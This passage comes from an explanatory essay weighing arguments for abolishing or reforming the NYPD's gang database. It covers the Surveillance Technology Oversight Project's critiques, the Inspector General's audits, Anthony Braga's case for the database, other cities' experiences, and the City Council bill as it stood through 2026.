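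Its main New York example is Kraig Lewis, an MBA student with no criminal record whom police arrested in a 2016 raid in the Bronx. According to Ratto and colleagues, federal prosecutors charged him with racketeering conspiracy, drug offenses and a firearms offense. A magistrate judge set bail at $1.5 million, but prosecutors appealed and the court revoked it before he could try to pay. Facing decades in prison, Lewis accepted a plea deal for five years. After he had spent 22 months in jail, the judge called the situation an "injustice" and released him.

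Ratto and colleagues write that prosecutors opposed Lewis's release solely because he was a supposed gang member. Even if so, the allegation may not have come from the NYPD's database. A footnote in their report cites Lewis himself for the claim that he was listed there. They also report that prosecutors did not allege gang membership for nearly half of the 120 defendants, so people could face charges in the case without a gang label.

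The Inspector General describes a similar case in which the person was definitely in the database. The person, who is not named, spent more than 18 months in jail after a mass arrest. Many of the more serious charges were dismissed, and the person pleaded guilty to a marijuana charge. The person blamed the database. Local prosecutors told the investigators that a listing does not determine charges or affect plea negotiations, and the Inspector General did not establish whether the listing had played a part.

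The Lewis case offers no evidence about immigration, and S.T.O.P. has even weaker support for linking the NYPD database to deportations. Blum wrote that police share gang information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. NYPD policy forbids sharing the database for immigration enforcement, and the department told the Inspector General that no outside agency had requested or received information from it. The immigration cases in *Guilt by Association* mostly involve ICE's own gang records. The report also cites Chicago's database, which immigration agencies searched more than 32,000 times.

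Information could still reach immigration authorities indirectly. During joint gang investigations, the NYPD may confirm to other law enforcement agencies that someone is on the list. In a separate review of the NYPD's dealings with immigration authorities, the New York City Department of Investigation found gaps in policy and practice that increase the risk of improper sharing.

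## Why abolish these tools instead of auditing them?

S.T.O.P. makes its fullest case for abolition in *Guilt by Association*, a paper solely about gang databases that Ratto and colleagues published in September 2023, five months after the Inspector General's report on the NYPD. They argue that reforms would leave serious harm in place even if police carried them out, and they predict that police will not. Inspectors have since tested that prediction in New York. The objection to even a well-run database is harder to test because it depends partly on values and partly on whether the database prevents shootings.

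### Five reforms

Ratto and colleagues compared audits of gang databases in New York, California, Chicago and Texas, along with a court's review of Boston's. The recommendations were nearly the same everywhere:

- Stricter criteria for adding people. Ratto and colleagues reply that officers could still treat Black kids hanging out on a stoop as gang members and ignore white kids doing the same.
- Notice and a right to appeal. Listed people would still have to clear their names, and some might already have accepted plea deals under pressure.
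- Automatic removal after a set period. The label would still follow a person for three or five years.
- Regular checks for bad data. These would reduce mistakes and abuses without eliminating them.
- Accountability to an outside body. Here they offer no separate objection, only doubt that police will comply.

The critique's best examples come from CalGang, California's shared gang database. In one year, only 11 of the more than 100,000 people listed got themselves removed. Without knowing how many applied, it is hard to tell whether officials turned most people down or few people knew they could ask. In 2016 state auditors also found 42 infants under the age of one in CalGang, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members. These entries are damning, but their discovery also shows that audits can find serious errors.

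Most of these objections amount to the claim that reform would leave some mistakes and burdens in place. The same is true of arrest records, so this can justify abolition only if the remaining harm outweighs any good the database does.

Ratto and colleagues also object to the database's purpose. Because it records gang membership, it would include people whom police do not suspect of any crime even if every record were accurate. None of the five reforms would change that, but Ratto and colleagues cite a federal regulation that could. It allows federally funded intelligence systems to keep information on a person only if that person is reasonably suspected of involvement in criminal conduct. If the NYPD applied that standard to every entry, it would meet much of the objection without abolishing the database, though the standard would not make officers add white gang members they now overlook.

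The constitutional arguments also support abolition less than they first appear to. Ratto and colleagues argue that listing people without notice or appeal violates due process, but a city could fix that by providing both. They also rely on the Floyd ruling to argue that the focus on Black and Latino people appears to violate equal protection, but the judge in that case did not abolish stop-and-frisk.

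### Cahn's own position

Cahn's early work was mostly about disclosure. The city's task force on automated decision systems, which he attended until January 2019, was supposed to recommend rules for government algorithms. He complained in the New York Daily News' *The irony behind de Blasio’s proposed robot tax* that it held no open meetings in its first year and that City Hall withheld information it could have supplied within hours. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported that agencies would not provide even a basic list of the systems they used. Recommendations filled eight of the 36 pages in the task force's final report.

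Cahn ended his Fast Company article by calling for a comprehensive analysis of how governments use algorithms, rather than a ban on them. The episode is a good argument for giving reviewers the power to obtain records, but a weaker one against audits in general, since the Inspector General later obtained hundreds of gang database files.

In December 2019 Cahn testified for the POST Act, a bill requiring the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance tool that describes the technology, the rules for its use and the safeguards for its data. In his testimony, *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2019) stressed that the bill "does not prohibit the NYPD from using new surveillance tools" and called the gang database "little better than high-tech 'Stop and Frisk.'"

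The following September, S.T.O.P. and more than 20 other groups asked the Inspector General to audit the database. Their letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2020), described an audit as a first step toward transparency, which would help the public decide whether the program should continue. Cahn went further in *Stop and Frisk Never Ended*, a message to supporters, where he hoped the resulting report would be "the first step in dismantling the NYPD's blanket surveillance of communities of color." He noted that similar investigations had helped shut down databases elsewhere.

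In 2020, Cahn treated an audit as a way to achieve abolition. His 2026 book with Selinger, which is not about policing, does not show whether he would now accept a reformed database.

### Pasco County

Cahn rejects a partial reform most clearly in the case of the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida. The office had used school grades and child welfare records to compile a secret list of more than 400 children it considered at risk of becoming criminals. After the Tampa Bay Times exposed the list, the school board and the sheriff announced that they had ended their data-sharing agreement.

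Cahn and Nina Borders, head of the local group Pasco Pride, disputed this in a 2021 Tampa Bay Times op-ed, *‘Predictive policing’ continues in Pasco’s school; it’s been amended, not ended*. They wrote that the revised agreement still gave the sheriff's office access to school records. The office's "Intelligence-Led Policing Analysts" had become "Criminal Intelligence Analysts," and nobody had told the parents of the children on the list. Cahn and Borders wanted the shared records erased, the parents notified and all future sharing banned.

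In 2024 the sheriff's office settled a federal lawsuit over its wider program and admitted in court that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. This supports Cahn's view that the program needed more than cosmetic changes. A different reform may still have worked, since the 2021 revision kept the access that critics most objected to.

Pasco is also weak evidence about the NYPD's area forecasts, because they do not name individuals. Neither Cahn's op-ed nor *Guilt by Association* explains why a department could not correct the statistical bias in such forecasts.

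### What the NYPD did after the 2023 audit

Ratto and colleagues wrote that the will to carry out reforms was "simply missing." They had reasons to think so. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that the city's police had "fallen critically short" of promises made two years earlier. In 2020 the Los Angeles police found falsified records among their own CalGang entries, four years after state auditors had warned about the system. Ratto and colleagues also accused New York's Inspector General of giving the NYPD time by not auditing the database until 2023. That accusation was unfair, because the investigation published in 2023 had taken more than four years.

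The NYPD rewrote its rules in October 2023, a month after *Guilt by Association* appeared. Michael Gerber, the department's deputy commissioner for legal matters, told the City Council in February 2025 that some changes went "well beyond" what the Inspector General had recommended, according to citymeetings.nyc. Inspectors then examined the files of 531 people to see whether the department had kept its promises. The New York City Department of Investigation's October 2025 follow-up gives a mixed picture:

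| What the NYPD accepted in 2023 | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Notify the parents of listed minors within 60 days | It had notified none |
| Have supervisors review renewals and removals | They did not |
| Name the outside agencies that may receive information | The policy did not name them |
| Document the evidence for new entries | Files had improved, but statements from the two "independent" sources looked like boilerplate |
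| Stop using sealed arrests to renew entries | No violations after the new instructions |

A few officers had listed themselves as one of the two independent sources. Reviews for at least 151 people were between six months and more than five years overdue. These people included 48 of the 59 minors whose files inspectors examined. The NYPD blamed a vendor's coding error for the minors' delays. After inspectors raised the problem, it said it had cut the longest delay to eight days.

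The department had fully carried out six of the original 17 recommendations and partly carried out four. It had accepted another but not yet carried it out, had rejected five, and was still considering one.

The follow-up added 13 recommendations, and the NYPD accepted all of them in a letter of January 15, 2026. They include quarterly checks for overdue reviews and annual figures on how many people the department adds, renews and removes. At least two restate promises from 2023 that supervisors will review renewals and that detectives will notify parents. None would give adults notice or a right to appeal, one of the five reforms that Ratto and colleagues found auditors recommending.

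This record contradicts the claim that police have no will to reform. But the NYPD failed for two years to keep a simple promise to parents, and it fixed several problems only after inspectors came back and found them. Repeated audits have achieved more than S.T.O.P. expected, though a single audit might have achieved little.

The number of recommendations accepted is also a poor measure of progress. In April 2026 the New York City Department of Investigation reported that more than 75% of the Inspector General's recommendations across all subjects had been "implemented, partially implemented, or accepted in principle." By that standard, the promise to notify parents counted as a success before the police had notified any.

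### Does the database prevent shootings?

Abolition is much easier to justify if the database does no good, as Ratto and colleagues claim. The criminologist Anthony Braga gives the fullest reply in *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts* (2026), an article in the New York policy journal Vital City.

Braga starts from the fact that a small number of people are involved in most gun violence. In a study of more than 20 cities, gangs and similar groups averaged less than 1% of the population but had links to more than half of shootings and homicides. By one estimate, gang members are victims or perpetrators in at least 65% of New York's shootings. After a gang shooting, police need to work out quickly who may retaliate and who may be shot next, and Braga argues that they can't do this without knowing who belongs to which group. The same knowledge supports "focused deterrence,"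 in which police, social services and community groups concentrate on the people at highest risk.

His main New York evidence is an evaluation of gang "takedowns" (coordinated enforcement actions) in public housing between 2011 and 2019. Shootings in and around the developments fell by about a third in the first year after a takedown, with no sign that many shootings had moved to other areas.

The takedowns had a large effect, but the evaluation, as Braga reports it, does not show how much the database contributed, because it does not compare takedowns that used the database with takedowns that did not. The earliest takedowns happened before the NYPD introduced the current database in 2013, although the department may have relied on older lists. Police might also be able to identify a violent crew from case files and witnesses without keeping thousands of other people on a list.

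Recent crime figures do not settle the matter either. The number of active entries in the database fell by 47% between December 2022 and October 2025. Shootings fell to a record low of 688 in 2025, and the NYPD counted 584 in the first 11 months of 2026, down from 653 in the same months of 2025. The larger list was evidently not necessary for low gun violence. But many other things affect shootings, and a shorter list could be more useful if it contains the right people.

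Ratto and colleagues quote Robin Petering's study of CalGang, which concluded that the database "has not been successful in reducing the rate of gang-related crime" in Los Angeles. They add that the number of gangs there grew sixfold during a $28 billion "war on gangs" in the 1980s and 1990s. That growth is evidence about the whole enforcement campaign rather than the database specifically. Petering's conclusion is more relevant, but CalGang is a different system from the NYPD's, and by S.T.O.P.'s own account, CalGang's records were full of errors. Its failure therefore does not prove that a more accurate database in New York would also fail.

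The NYPD could provide better evidence by recording which database searches gave detectives a new lead, and whether that lead helped solve or prevent a shooting. According to Ratto and colleagues, the Inspector General repeatedly asked the department in a 2023 report to clarify how the database helps solve or prevent crimes.

### Would police cast a wider net without it?

Braga also warns that abolition could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If officers don't know who belongs to a gang, they may stop many more young men of color after a shooting. He compares this with "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In an experiment with fictitious applicants, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before such laws took effect and 43% more afterward. Employers apparently relied more on race when they had less information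 about individuals.

His other example is Boston, which had no effective strategy against gang violence through the early 1990s. Police there frequently stopped Black youths indiscriminately, especially after the murder of Carol Stuart in 1989.

Braga acknowledges that he knows of no research on whether abolishing a gang database increases or reduces the burden of policing. The comparison with employers is imperfect because employers learn nothing about an applicant's record from a job application without the box, whereas NYPD officers would still have arrest records and investigative files. A gang label also differs from a conviction in that it is made by police officers rather than a court.

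The Vital City article also argues from psychology, where researchers have found that structured rules usually produce more consistent decisions than individual intuition. This finding favors a database with clear criteria over officers' private hunches, but it gives less support to the database that inspectors described in 2025. Some of that database's sources gave no context for their belief that a person was in a gang, so it could record hunches without applying structured rules to them.

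Braga accepts that gang databases have suffered from vague criteria and weak oversight, and he favors further reform. Route Fifty's *Is gang activity on the rise?* (2018) made an earlier version of this argument: "The opposite of bad data is not no data, but good data." It also cited a high, though imperfect, match between the names in gang databases and people's own reports of membership. If that holds in New York, many entries are correct, but they can still name people whom police do not suspect of a crime.

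### Cities that dropped their databases

Portland, Oregon, announced in 2017 that it was deleting its gang database. According to Ratto and colleagues, policymakers decided that the hostility the database caused in Black and Latino communities outweighed any benefit. Residents suspected that police were sharing the list with employers, landlords and immigration authorities.

Los Angeles police withdrew permanently from CalGang after their 2020 audit, and California's attorney general cut off other agencies' access to the department's entries. Cahn hoped an audit in New York would also lead to a shutdown.

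Chicago's experience was more discouraging for S.T.O.P. After a critical audit, the police decided to scrap their database but announced plans to replace it. In November 2022 the new system was close to launch, and its policy still did not require police to notify the people listed. Abolishing a database may accomplish little unless the law also forbids a replacement.

Nobody has published good evidence on what happened to crime after cities abolished their gang databases. Althea Stevens, the New York council member leading the effort to abolish the NYPD's database, cited cities where crime had not risen, but citymeetings.nyc's summary of her remarks, *Council Member Althea V. Stevens advocates for abolishing NYPD's gang database* (2025), gives no figures. Even if crime stayed flat in Portland, researchers would need to compare it with similar cities that kept their lists.

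### The Council and the mayor

Stevens's first bill, Intro 798, would have abolished the NYPD's database and banned a successor. S.T.O.P. interpreted the ban broadly, describing it in *Abolish Gang Database (Intro 0798-2024, Stevens)* as covering any other surveillance tool "predicated on association, including gang or crew labels." A ban that broad would prevent the NYPD from rebuilding the list under another name, as Chicago planned to do. It would also strengthen Braga's objection, because police could lose other ways of recording who belongs to a violent crew. The Council held a hearing on the bill in February 2025, but it never left committee, and the Council's record, *Abolishing the criminal group database and prohibiting the establishment of a successor* (2024), lists it as "Laid Over."

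While running for mayor in 2025, Zohran Mamdani seemed to support abolition. He called the database a "vast dragnet" and said his administration would not use it. After winning, he kept Jessica Tisch as police commissioner. At their first joint news conference at police headquarters, Tisch praised the database as "a tool that has helped us," Newsday reported.

On April 6, 2026, Mamdani moved toward reform. He said he had made his criticisms clear, but he pointed to the NYPD's changes and said their results were "part of the active discussion that we're having," according to Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database* (2026). The next day, S.T.O.P. (2026), by then led by Dahl, said it was concerned that he had backtracked on his pledge.

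Mamdani has acted on another of his policing pledges. In November, he and Tisch announced that they were disbanding the Strategic Response Group, which polices protests, and replacing it with three new teams (Wang, 2026, *NYPD's Strategic Response Group disbanded as Mamdani outlines major police overhaul*).

Stevens had meanwhile reintroduced her proposal in the New York City Council on January 29, 2026, as Intro 460 (2026), with the same title. The bill has 26 sponsors, a bare majority of the Council's 51 members, and the support of Public Advocate Jumaane Williams. On December 4, 2026, it was still in the Committee on Public Safety.
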